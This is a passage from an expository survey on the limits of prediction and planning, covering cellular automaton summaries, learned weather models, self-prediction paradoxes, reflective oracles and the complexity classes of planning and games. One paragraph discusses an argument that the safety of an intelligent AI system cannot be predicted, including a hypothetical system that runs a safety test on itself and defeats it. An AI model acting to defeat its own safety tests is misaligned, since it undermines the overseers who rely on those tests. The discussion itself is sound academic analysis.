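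A forecaster could also simulate rule 110 faster by using a table of large blocks that leaves out patterns that cannot arise after the first few steps. For blocks of 21 cells, this reduces the table to about 3% of its full $2^{63}$ entries, which is still nearly $3 \times 10^{17}$. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the saving at any given block size is only a constant factor.

They explain that a summary can discard two sorts of detail. Some details do not affect the system's long-run behaviour, and dropping them loses nothing but cannot turn a complex automaton into a simple one. Rule 146 became simple only because its summary discarded details that do affect the future, so the summary cannot be used to answer questions about them.

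A universal automaton can still have a summary that is predictable and informative. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed one with 14 colours that can simulate every other cellular automaton. Their design left some entries in its rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its colour. They grouped cells in blocks of two and found a four-colour summary that never changes. It records the positions of three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. A forecaster would know where those structures will be at any later time without being able to predict the computation around them.

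Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. They assumed that a universal automaton must be irreducible, but Zwirn considers the irreducibility of rule 110 unproved. Their examples don't depend on that assumption, because the condition on summaries holds whether or not the detailed process has a shortcut.

### What a summary can leave out

A system's rule determines which summaries of its behavior follow predictable laws, and a planner can only choose among those. An insurer may be able to set premiums by forecasting next year's total number of house fires, but a fire brigade also needs to know which house will burn.

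Uricchio and Scagliola (2026) discuss the regulation of quantum technologies in *Governing the Rule Space*. They accept that totals and averages may be predictable even when the whole course of events is not, and they ask regulators to state which quantity they want to predict and over what period. If the available summary omits something crucial to a decision, they recommend comparing how different rules might work out and revising the rules later. They treat the irreducibility of legal systems as a working hypothesis.

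Sornette is more optimistic about finding useful summaries. He argues that markets and ecosystems often show warning signs before a sudden change, such as slower recovery from shocks and stronger correlations between their parts. These signs indicate that a change is approaching, but not exactly when. He reports that his group issued warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before major falls in Chinese share prices. He does not give the number of false alarms, so these successes do not show how reliable the method is.

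A summary can also be as hard to predict as the details. Two examples are the 63-colour version of rule 110 and the row of cells in which Noronha combined three trivial rules to imitate rule 110. Someone who studied Noronha's three rules separately would expect the system to be simple, and would discover that it can run any program only by looking at it in blocks.

### The search for a good summary

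Testing a proposed summary is straightforward when the blocks are small, but the number of candidates soon becomes too large to test them all as the blocks grow. For blocks of $N$ cells and two summary colours, there are $2^{2^N} - 2$ possible maps, leaving out the two that give every block the same colour. This gives 14 maps for $N = 2$, 65,534 for $N = 4$, and more than four billion for $N = 5$. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested every map up to $N = 4$. They also used a second method that starts by merging two block patterns and then merges any others the condition requires.

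*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the exhaustive search for two-colour summaries to block size $N = 7$ on an ordinary laptop. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ maps at that size, and testing them one at a time, at a thousand per second, would take more than $10^{27}$ years. Song and Grochow instead assign colours to one block pattern after another, work out which other colours must follow, and abandon a partial map as soon as it breaks the condition. They found 56 new pairs of automata in which one is a summary of the other, all at block sizes 5 and 6. They found no summary for the 16 automata on which earlier searches had also failed.

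Their method is much faster in practice, though the work still grows about tenfold with each extra cell. The amount of work also depends heavily on luck. In one search at $N = 7$, starting with a different block pattern reduced the comparisons from 241,000 to 60. Nobody knows how hard the problem is in general. Song and Grochow show that it belongs to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time, and ask whether it is complete for that class. If it is, a widely believed conjecture implies that some exhaustive searching is unavoidable.

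Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that almost every automaton has a summary if the blocks are large enough. The table for large blocks has an enormous number of entries, but they all follow from the eight entries of the original rule, so the table must be very regular. They had no proof that this regularity produces summaries, but among the random automata they tested, those with more regular tables were more likely to have one. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, also found that the proportion of automata with a summary rises strongly with block size.

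Part of this trend comes from trivial summaries. Larger blocks have more patterns that cannot arise, and one such pattern is enough for a summary like the one based on 01010. The 16 resistant automata have no such patterns at any block size. Each always copies or reverses the colour of one outer neighbour, depending on the other two cells. For any desired row, one can therefore construct, cell by cell, a row that leads to it. If rule 30 has a summary, it must be less trivial, and nobody has a method for proving that none exists.

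### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram accepts that parts of an irreducible system can be predictable. He wrote in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that whenever a system is irreducible overall, "there are also an infinite number of pockets of computational reducibility". These are aspects of the system that someone can work out with limited effort. He considers them the reason science is possible.

A system can have infinitely many pockets of reducibility without any of them being useful. Rule 30, for example, has infinitely many predictable diagonals along its left edge, but none of them gives the colour of the millionth cell in the centre column. Wolfram says it is not clear in advance how much the pockets will matter for things people care about.

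In 2013 the ecologist Brian Beckage, with Stuart Kauffman and others, argued that living systems are irreducible in ways that physical ones are not. The parts of a gas stay the same, but individuals of the same species differ, and evolution produces new traits whose usefulness depends on the other organisms present. In human societies, people also imagine new possibilities and bring them about. A summary that works now may therefore lack a variable that becomes important later. This is an argument about likely obstacles, not a proof, and ecology does have reliable summaries. For example, larger islands usually have more species than smaller ones in the same region, although we can't tell from this pattern which species will be there in a century.

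### Neural networks as predictors

A neural network trained to predict a system may find a summary or shortcut that no person has noticed. Wolfram suggests that this is how networks successfully predict protein structure. For his 2024 essay, he trained networks on cellular automata and other simple processes. The networks predicted regular behaviour well but failed on the details of complicated behaviour. These small networks are weak evidence about what later systems could do, but other experiments give similar evidence.

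Later in 2024, Mikhail Burtsev trained transformers on rows generated by many cellular automaton rules. The transformers could infer a rule from examples and predict the next row accurately. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict several steps ahead without producing the rows in between. Deeper networks did better on these longer predictions. These results are consistent with the networks applying the rule step by step inside their layers, without a shortcut.

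A neural network with $2n + 1$ layers can compute $n$ steps of the Game of Life exactly, but Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon found in 2020 that networks of this minimal size rarely learned to do so. Learning the task required many more adjustable parameters than performing it does. Because training can fail to find a solution that is known to exist, a network's failure to predict a process is weak evidence that the process has no shortcut.

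### Faster weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the most important practical test of learned emulators, networks trained to reproduce the results of a slower simulation. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate its physics in short time steps. Learned models typically advance the forecast six hours or more per step. They train on decades of past weather that a physics-based model has reconstructed from observations.

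In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its learned weather model, GraphCast, could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised machine, while a conventional forecast could take hours on a supercomputer. In July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly using a learned model that produces many alternative forecasts at once. According to the Centre, it runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system, uses about a thousandth of the energy and is up to 20% more accurate on some measures.

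These models show that a physics-based simulation calculates far more detail than the forecast requires, because much of the fine detail has little effect on the quantities that forecasters want. But a faster forecast does not necessarily reach further into the future, because the bound on a chaotic system's prediction horizon, given in the first section, does not depend on the speed of the computer. Forecasters can use the time they save to run thousands of forecasts from slightly different starting states, which gives them better estimates of the chance of a storm but does not remove the uncertainty about whether it will come.

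A faster computer can predict further ahead when the starting state is known exactly and computing time is the only limit, but the gain can be smaller than the increase in speed. Running rule 30 directly for $n$ steps takes work proportional to $n^2$, so a machine a thousand times faster gets only about 32 times as far in the same time.

Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged this estimate by using GraphCast, a learned weather model, to search for better starting states. With the adjusted states, the average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. However, the search used the weather that followed, which no forecaster has in advance. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different learned model, its error fell by at most 21%,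 so some of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's flaws.

Another reason to doubt that learned models can reveal the true limit is that they may miss the early growth of small errors. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig ran one of these models, Pangu-Weather, from starting states that differed very slightly. Such differences grow rapidly at first in physics-based simulations, but they did not in Pangu-Weather. A model that leaves out this early growth can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

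## Why a predictor inside the world cannot predict everything

An embedded predictor, meaning one that is part of the world it predicts, can always face a question to which any answer it gives will be false. More speed or knowledge does not help, because giving the answer changes the outcome. Meteorologists can treat a forecast as separate from the weather because it has almost no effect on the weather, but a predictor cannot do this when its forecast changes what it describes.

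### A lamp that does the opposite

Suppose a machine must announce at 11 o'clock whether a lamp will be lit at noon. A sensor on the lamp detects the announcement, and the switch stays off if the machine says "lit" and turns on if it says "dark". Philosophers call such a lamp a counterpredictive device. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a similar box with a red and a green light and stresses how ordinary it is. Any programmer can write a deterministic program that prints 1 when it reads 0, and 0 when it reads 1.

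The puzzle comes from five premises:

1. The laws of nature and the present state of the world determine whether the lamp will be lit at noon.
2. The machine has all the relevant facts and calculates without error.
3. The machine announces "lit" or "dark" at 11 o'clock.
4. The announcement reaches the lamp.
5. The lamp works as designed.

The first two premises guarantee a correct announcement only if a machine that can work out the answer can also announce it. This unstated assumption is false, so the two premises don't contradict the other three, which guarantee a false announcement. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, who revived the puzzle in 2010, supposed that the machine announces "dark" whenever its calculation does not settle on an answer. Anyone who knows this can work out that the lamp will be lit, and so can the machine. But the machine can't announce "lit", because the lamp would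 then stay dark.

The machine can succeed if its answer never reaches the lamp, because premise 4 is then false. The answer could be sealed in an envelope, or spoken aloud while the lamp is in a soundproof room. Premise 3 is false if the machine can choose when to answer. It could then wait until a microsecond before noon, too late for the switch to move, though few people would call that a prediction.

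An observer outside the world avoids the problem because premise 3 does not apply. The observer's prediction is not an event in the world, so it cannot affect the lamp. Someone who simulates the machine and the lamp on a separate computer is in nearly the same position, as long as nobody passes on the result.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. An outside observer has three unknowns: the announcement, the state of the lamp and the observer's own prediction. The laws fix the first two, and the observer sets the third equal to the second. The machine has only two unknowns, because its prediction is the announcement. The laws already fix both, and a correct prediction must also satisfy a third equation, that the announcement matches the lamp's state. The two may happen to match, but determinism does not guarantee it.

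### The debate since Popper

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics does not allow complete prediction from within the world. One of his arguments was that a calculating machine can never finish describing itself, because describing its latest calculation is a further calculation that also has to be described. Another applied Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to a machine that has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could respond to all mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

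In 1960 Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, considered a scientist who calculates from the state of a woman's brain that she will choose tea. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would change, and the calculation might no longer apply. The scientist could look instead for a prediction that would be accurate if she believed it. But that prediction would describe a brain containing the belief, so it would be inaccurate if she rejected it. MacKay concluded that there is no prediction she would be both right to believe and wrong to reject, and he called her choice "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. His critics pointed out that a silent onlooker can still predict the choice correctly. The indeterminacy limits what anyone can tell her in advance, but it does not show that the outcome is open.

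In 1965, Michael Scriven tried to show that a person can defeat a prediction even if it is never announced. He imagined someone who wants to avoid being predicted and has the same facts and computing power as the predictor. She works out the prediction herself and does the opposite.

David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both parties have enough time to finish their calculations, which may be impossible. Each has to work out what the other's calculation will produce, so each needs more time the longer the other calculates. Suppose each must simulate the other's whole calculation and then take one more step. If the predictor takes $p$ steps and the avoider $a$, they need $p \geq a+1$ and $a \geq p+1$, which cannot both hold. Either could still outcalculate a given opponent, so a secret prediction can succeed if the predictor has enough of an advantage in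 computing power. The lamp involves no such race, because it responds after the prediction is announced and needs only enough time to flip a switch.

Ismael adds a reason to doubt that any embedded predictor could have all the facts that premise 2 grants it. Under determinism, the total state of the world fixes the future, but a collection of particular facts, however large, does so only with the added fact that nothing else exists that could interfere. Relativity makes the problem worse, because what happens here a day from now can depend on anything now within a light-day, or about 26 billion kilometres, and light leaving those places now has not yet reached us. This rules out Laplace's all-knowing intelligence as an inhabitant of the world. It matters much less for ordinary forecasts, which rarely go wrong because of something arriving from so far away.

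The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that people cannot generally predict their own decisions with less work than it takes to make them, a claim close to computational irreducibility. Ismael objects that speed doesn't matter, because someone with an instant simulation of her own decision could read the result and then decide otherwise. Syrakos, in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, concludes more modestly from the debate that nobody can predict an event while also acting to make the prediction false.

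### Wolpert's theorem on inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a general result that does not depend on the lamp example. Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup function $X$ gives the device's starting arrangement, including its program, data and the question. The conclusion function $Y$ gives its final answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

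Let $\Gamma$ be any quantity that depends on the history, such as tomorrow's rainfall. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup $x$ such that

$$Y(u) = 1 \ \text{ exactly when } \ \Gamma(u) = \gamma, \quad \text{for every history } u \text{ with } X(u) = x.$$

For any amount of rainfall, such as 10 millimetres, someone can set up the device so that it is certain to answer correctly whether that amount will fall.

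For every device, there is a quantity it cannot infer. Let $\Gamma = -Y$, the opposite of the device's own conclusion. To answer correctly whether $\Gamma$ equals 1, the device would have to conclude 1 exactly when it concludes −1, which is impossible.

Wolpert turns this into a question about the future. He considers every state of the world at 11 o'clock in which the device's display shows "yes", and the set of states these lead to at noon under the laws of physics. He then asks the device whether the world at noon will be outside that set. If the display shows "yes" at 11, the world will be inside the set, so the answer is wrong. If it shows "no", and the laws never turn two different states into the same one, the world will be outside the set, so that answer is wrong too. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) shows that Laplace himself could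 not answer this kind of question correctly, whatever his computing power.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the device works, so it applies even to a device that could solve the halting problem. It does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. It still holds if the device's program contains the right answer, or if the device is allowed to answer after noon.

The awkward question is about the device's own answer, although it looks like one about the world at noon. Every device fails to infer some quantity, but Wolpert also proves that for every quantity there is some device that infers it. He notes that the limits are often irrelevant in practice because people usually want to know about particular quantities, not all of them.

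He also proved that two devices cannot both infer each other if they are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If both could infer each other, someone could set up the first to give the same conclusion as the second, and the second to give the opposite conclusion to the first, which is impossible.

Wolpert illustrates this with a grid in which each square holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the row, and its conclusion is the purple spin. The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. The purple device can infer the yellow one if the two spins agree in every square of one row and disagree in every square of another. But every column crosses both rows, so no column has matching spins in every square, and the yellow device cannot infer the purple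 one.

### Breuer's theorem on self-measurement

Predicting from complete data also requires collecting the data. In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For example, a system might consist of three switches, two of which serve as a memory for recording the positions of all three. The three switches have eight possible states, but the memory has only four, so it cannot have a different record for each.

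Counting states is not enough for infinite systems, because a part can have as many states as the whole, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Breuer relied instead on consistency. If the apparatus records that the whole system is in a certain state, the apparatus must itself be in the condition that state describes. Some states of the whole system differ only outside the apparatus. The apparatus is in the same condition in each of these states, so it would have the same record and could not tell them apart.

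The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or stochastic. It does not prevent the apparatus from measuring things outside itself, or a second apparatus from measuring the first.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

People who publish a forecast can sometimes take its effect into account. Suppose that announcing a turnout of $x$ in an election produces an actual turnout of

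$$f(x) = 0.7 - 0.4x,$$

perhaps because a high forecast persuades some people that their vote isn't needed. An announcement of 70% produces a turnout of 42%, and an announcement of 42% produces 53.2%. But an announcement of 50% produces $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$, so it comes true. Mathematicians call 0.5 a fixed point of $f$. In this case pollsters could also reach it by trial and error, because if they announce each result as the next forecast, the distance from 0.5 shrinks by 60% every time.

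In 1954 Herbert Simon used a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer to show that self-fulfilling election forecasts exist under general conditions, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about economic forecasts. The main condition is that the response $f$ is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. The proof is short when the forecast is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. The difference $f(x) - x$ cannot be negative at $x = 0$ or positive at $x = 1$. By continuity, the difference must be zero for some $x$ from 0 to 1, and a forecast of that $x$ comes true.

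Without continuity, there may be no such forecast. If 40% of people vote after any forecast of 50% or more, and 60% vote after any lower forecast, then every forecast is wrong. The lamp is an extreme case because it allows only two forecasts, and each produces the opposite result.

Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast. If the true turnout after an announcement of $x$ were $0.8 - 0.4x$, announcing 50% would produce a turnout of 60%.

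There may also be several fixed points. Suppose that when a regulator forecasts that a share $x$ of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings, the share who do so is $3x^2 - 2x^3$. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% would all come true, so accuracy alone cannot determine which to publish, and the forecast becomes partly a decision. In an example from Ismael, someone asks a predictor what answer is about to appear on its display. Any answer is correct, so the predictor can choose one for its effects.

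### Random answers and reflective oracles

In computing theory, an oracle is a hypothetical component that answers a particular kind of question, including questions that no program can answer. An oracle for the halting problem could predict whether any ordinary program halts, but it could not do the same for machines that consult it, since one of them could ask about itself and do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed how an oracle can avoid this kind of contradiction by giving random answers where any fixed answer would fail.

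A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that consult it. Given a number $p$ and a machine $M$ that always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle answers "yes" if $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$ and "no" if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

Now take a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the machine would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered "no", the machine would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

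Querying the oracle twice doesn't help the machine, because the oracle makes a fresh random choice each time. Anyone can learn the machine's probability by querying other values of $p$, since the oracle always answers "yes" for 0.4 and "no" for 0.6. But the oracle gives no information about what the machine will do on a particular run. The contradiction disappears because the oracle only has to predict a probability, not the outcome.

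Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a single such oracle exists for all these machines. Brouwer's theorem needs a continuous response, but the correct answer here jumps from "yes" to "no" as the probability falls below $p$. Kakutani's theorem can handle this jump because it allows a range of acceptable responses at a single point, and at exactly $p$ every mixture of "yes" and "no" is acceptable.

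The general proof gives no way to compute the oracle's answers. For a finite set of machines that query the oracle only about each other, and only a limited number of times, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable answers by solving a specially constructed game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct strategies for players who predict each other. These strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though we may never know that the latest guess is final.

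### How much is ruled out

These arguments rule out a predictor that is right about everything, including itself and the effects of its predictions, but a predictor could still be right about most other things. A computer that calculates Jupiter's orbit exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but the pull is so small that astronomers can ignore it. Ismael considers such interference negligible for cosmology and the tides, but very disruptive in social life, where people vote, trade and argue partly in response to what others expect of them.

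Keeping a prediction secret helps only while the predictor does nothing to reveal it. A trader who privately forecasts a rise in a share price may push the price up by buying, and other traders may notice. However, a predictor can often describe a reaction that it cannot prevent. The machine could correctly announce that the lamp will do the opposite of its next prediction, since the lamp responds only to "lit" and "dark".

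Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a self-prediction argument to suggest that nobody may be able to predict whether a highly intelligent AI system will be safe. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. If a simple test could predict whether the system's decisions would be safe, the system could run the test on itself and know the result before deliberating. They conclude that no such test exists.

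They admit that the first assumption rests on intuition and accept that an outsider who knew enough about a brain could predict its decisions. The assumption is also less plausible for broad questions than for exact ones. For example, someone who hasn't yet decided between pasta and ratatouille can already be sure they won't choose poison.

A system that ran the test and then did the opposite could still make the test wrong, as in Scriven's version of the puzzle. But a safety test only needs to be right when it declares a system safe. If it returns "not shown to be safe" in every uncertain case, a system that then does the opposite and behaves safely makes the test wrong but does no harm.

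## The complexity of planning and of generalised games

A planner has to choose among many courses of action, whereas a predictor has to work out what one process will do. Even if the planner could foresee the result of each course of action instantly, there might be too many to compare. The standard kinds of planning problem range from solvable in polynomial time to undecidable.

### Facts, actions and a goal

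Most researchers describe planning problems in a notation that goes back to STRIPS, a planner from around 1970 for a mobile robot. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a version in which a problem starts with a finite list of facts, each either true or false. A starting state gives the facts that are true at the start, and a goal gives those that must be true or false at the end. Each action has preconditions and effects. If the preconditions are met, the action makes some facts true and others false, and otherwise it does nothing. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

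One planning problem has three blocks, with C on A, and A and B on the table. The goal is to get A on B and B on C. Twelve facts, such as "C is on A" and "nothing is on B", are enough to describe any arrangement, and there are 18 possible moves. A planner that starts by putting B on C leaves A at the bottom of the pile. One that moves C aside and puts A on B has to take A off again. The plan that works puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

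A problem with $n$ facts has up to $2^n$ states. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has at most $2^n - 1$ actions, and some problems need that many. One example has 20 switches in a row, all off, and the goal is to have them all on. An action can turn a switch on only if every switch to its right is on, and it turns those others off. Only one action is possible at each step, and these actions take the switches through every setting in binary order, which requires 1,048,575 actions.

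The Tower of Hanoi puzzle starts with discs stacked in order of size on one of three pegs. The player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Fewer than 300 facts describe the puzzle with 20 discs, but solving it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, gives the usual solution: move all the discs except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, then move the others on top of it. Applying the same rule to each smaller pile generates every move. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ discs take $2^n - 1$. At one move per second, 20 discs take about 12 days and 64 discs take about 585 billion years.

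A planner can find any single move in the plan without working through the earlier ones. The disc that moves at step $k$ is the smallest if $k$ is odd, the next smallest if $k$ is divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so on. A million is divisible by $2^6$ but not by $2^7$, so the millionth move is of the seventh-smallest disc. Writing out the whole plan takes exponential time for any planner, but a planner that only has to supply the next move, or a rule for finding it, doesn't need to write it out.

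### Why planning is PSPACE-complete

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can search for a very long plan without storing it. Suppose $n$ facts describe each state. To check whether a plan of at most $2^n$ steps leads from one state to another, the computer tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks whether a plan of half the length covers each half. It does those two checks in the same way, one after the other, and reuses the memory. The length halves each time, so the computer only has to store about $n$ levels of halfway points, with $n$ bits for each state. For 300 facts, that comes to a few tens of kilobytes. The search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but PSPACE limits only memory.

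Bylander showed that no problem in PSPACE is harder than planning by translating the run of any Turing machine with a limited tape into a planning problem. The facts record the symbol in each cell, the position of the head and the machine's state, and three actions carry out each step. The goal is reachable exactly when the machine accepts its input. No action needs more than two preconditions or two effects. If the machine is deterministic, only one action is possible at each point, as with the row of switches, so the difficulty comes from the length of the plan rather than from choosing between actions.

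Choosing among actions can also make planning hard, even when plans are short. If no action can make a fact false, each useful action permanently adds at least one fact, so no plan needs more than $n$ actions. Deciding whether a plan exists is still NP-complete, because making a fact true too early can block an action needed later. Bylander found polynomial-time methods only under severe restrictions, such as when every action has a single effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified version of the blocks problem meets these conditions, and a planner can always solve it by putting every block on the table and building the goal from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan for the blocks problem is NP-hard.

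Planning can even be undecidable if actions can create new objects without limit, because the number of facts is then infinite.

### Chance and hidden information

In a Markov decision process, an action can have several possible results, each with a known probability, and each step earns a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the planner looks for one with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. For example, a shop that can hold up to 1,000 units might decide every morning how many to order. A computer can work out the best order for each stock level on the last day, use those results to do the same for the day before, and continue back to the first day. With 100 possible order sizes, planning a year takes about 37 billion basic operations, or less than a minute at a billion per second.

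*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987), showed that solving a Markov decision process is P-complete. A computer can therefore do it in polynomial time, but extra processors probably can't speed it up much. If actions have no random results, a parallel machine can solve the problem very fast.

These results apply when the input lists every state, so its size grows with the number of states. A list of 300 true-or-false facts can describe about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, too many for an algorithm to visit one by one. If the input is instead a list of facts and actions with random effects, the same problem is EXPTIME-complete.

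Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered planners that cannot see the state directly, such as a doctor who sees test results but not the disease. A policy must specify an action for every possible history of observations. With two possible test results per visit, 30 visits allow about a billion histories. The planner can replace the history with its current probabilities for each state, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that this summarises the possible histories without reducing their number. The problem is PSPACE-complete even when the states are listed explicitly and the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

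The proof uses a game about a logical formula with many conditions. Chance secretly picks one condition, and then the player and chance take turns setting the variables to true or false. The player loses if the secret condition is false at the end. Because the player doesn't know which condition was picked, they can be sure of winning only by making every condition true whatever chance does. Deciding whether that is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

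With no limit on the horizon, the problem becomes undecidable. A 1999 result shows that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. Some proofs of this kind store strings of symbols in the digits of a probability, much as Moore stored a tape in the digits of a particle's position. The problem remains undecidable even if later rewards count for less, but this then matters only when the planner needs an exact answer. If each day's reward counts for 10% less than the previous day's, all rewards after the first hundred days add up to less than 0.003% of the largest possible total, so a planner can ignore them and still come very close to the best result.

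### Teams that cannot share what they see

Planning for a team is harder still if each member has to act on different information. The plan can be made centrally in advance, but the members must carry it out without knowing what the others have seen. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that this problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, for teams of two or more, even when the number of steps to plan is smaller than the number of states.

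Bernstein and colleagues start from a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to cover an $n$ by $n$ grid with given types of square tile so that neighbouring tiles match and a certain tile is in the corner. The number $n$ is written in binary, so a short description can specify a huge grid. They turn this puzzle into a test for two people in separate rooms. Each person is told the position of a randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The pair lose a point if their squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match, if they have the same square but name different tiles, or if either names the wrong tile for the corner.

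To be sure of never losing a point, the pair must agree in advance on a valid tiling of the entire grid, since any two squares might come up. For a grid about a million squares wide, the test lasts some 80 steps, one for each binary digit of the four coordinates, but the tiling has to cover about a trillion squares. If the two could talk during the test, they would only need to choose tiles that suited the two squares they were given.

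*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that a channel that makes every observation public turns the team's problem back into a single planner's problem. However, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding communication did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of team problem they studied. The two claims are compatible if messages carry a penalty, because the team then also has to plan when to send them. Goldman and Zilberstein also found much easier team problems. For example, the complexity can fall if each member's actions affect only that member's part of the world, and they give polynomial-time algorithms for some problems in which the team has to reach a goal.

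### Chess, Go and Magic: The Gathering

An opponent makes planning harder because the planner needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. The town-naming game in the first section is in PSPACE because a game can't have more moves than there are towns on the list. Chess pieces can move back and forth, so a forced win on an $n$ by $n$ board may take exponentially many moves. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position on such a board is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983.

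The complexity class can depend on minor rules. Official chess lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If a similar limit on larger boards grew only polynomially with $n$, games would be short enough to put the problem in PSPACE. Robson's proof for Go uses rules that forbid only the immediate return to the previous position, so long cycles of captures are possible. Some versions of the rules forbid a return to any earlier position, and their exact class is unknown.

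In the card game Magic: The Gathering, working out who will win can be undecidable. In 2019 Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick described a position, possible with legal tournament decks, in which every remaining move is forced and the cards carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine. Creature tokens serve as the tape. Each creature's type stands for a symbol, and its strength shows how far it is from the head. One player wins exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can determine the winner from every position of this kind. Because the moves are forced, the result limits prediction rather than strategy. The construction works because the game has no limit on the number of tokens or their strength.

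### From n by n to 8 by 8

An ordinary chessboard has a fixed number of squares, and by one careful estimate there are about $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions. A table listing the right result for each position exists mathematically, and a program that looked up the answer would take constant time. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as the board gets larger. The theorem about chess would therefore still be true if the 8-by-8 game were impossible to solve in practice, or if it were easy and the difficulty began on boards a thousand squares wide.

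A game that is hard in general can still be solved at its standard size, as draughts was. Robson proved that $n$ by $n$ draughts is EXPTIME-complete too, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed by computer that perfect play on the usual 8-by-8 board leads to a draw. Nobody has done this for chess, although programs have long played it better than any person.

Theorists can sometimes prove that a problem is infeasible to solve at a specific input size. In 2002 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved this for statements of at most 610 symbols in a certain language of formal logic. Any circuit that decides whether each of these statements is true needs at least $10^{125}$ gates, far more than would fit in the observable universe. No comparable bound exists for 8-by-8 chess or for any everyday planning task.

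The results also differ in how firmly they rule out a fast general method:

| Problem | Class | Does ruling out a polynomial-time method need a conjecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision process, all states listed and visible | P-complete | a polynomial-time method exists |
| Planning from facts, without chance | PSPACE-complete | yes, that P ≠ PSPACE |
| Decision process, states listed but partly hidden, limited horizon | PSPACE-complete | yes, that P ≠ PSPACE |
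| Planning from facts, with chance but nothing hidden | EXPTIME-complete | no |
| Chess or Go on an $n$ by $n$ board | EXPTIME-complete | no |
| Team with separate information, limited horizon | NEXP-complete | no |
| Decision process, partly hidden, unlimited horizon | undecidable | no |

Papers do not always distinguish these cases. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, the best policy is "provably not computable" in polynomial time if the controller has incomplete information or the system's description is very compact. For incomplete information alone, the usual result is PSPACE-completeness, which makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely but does not rule one out. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, more carefully describe PSPACE-complete problems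 as "probably intractable".

### Whether a nearly optimal plan is easier to find

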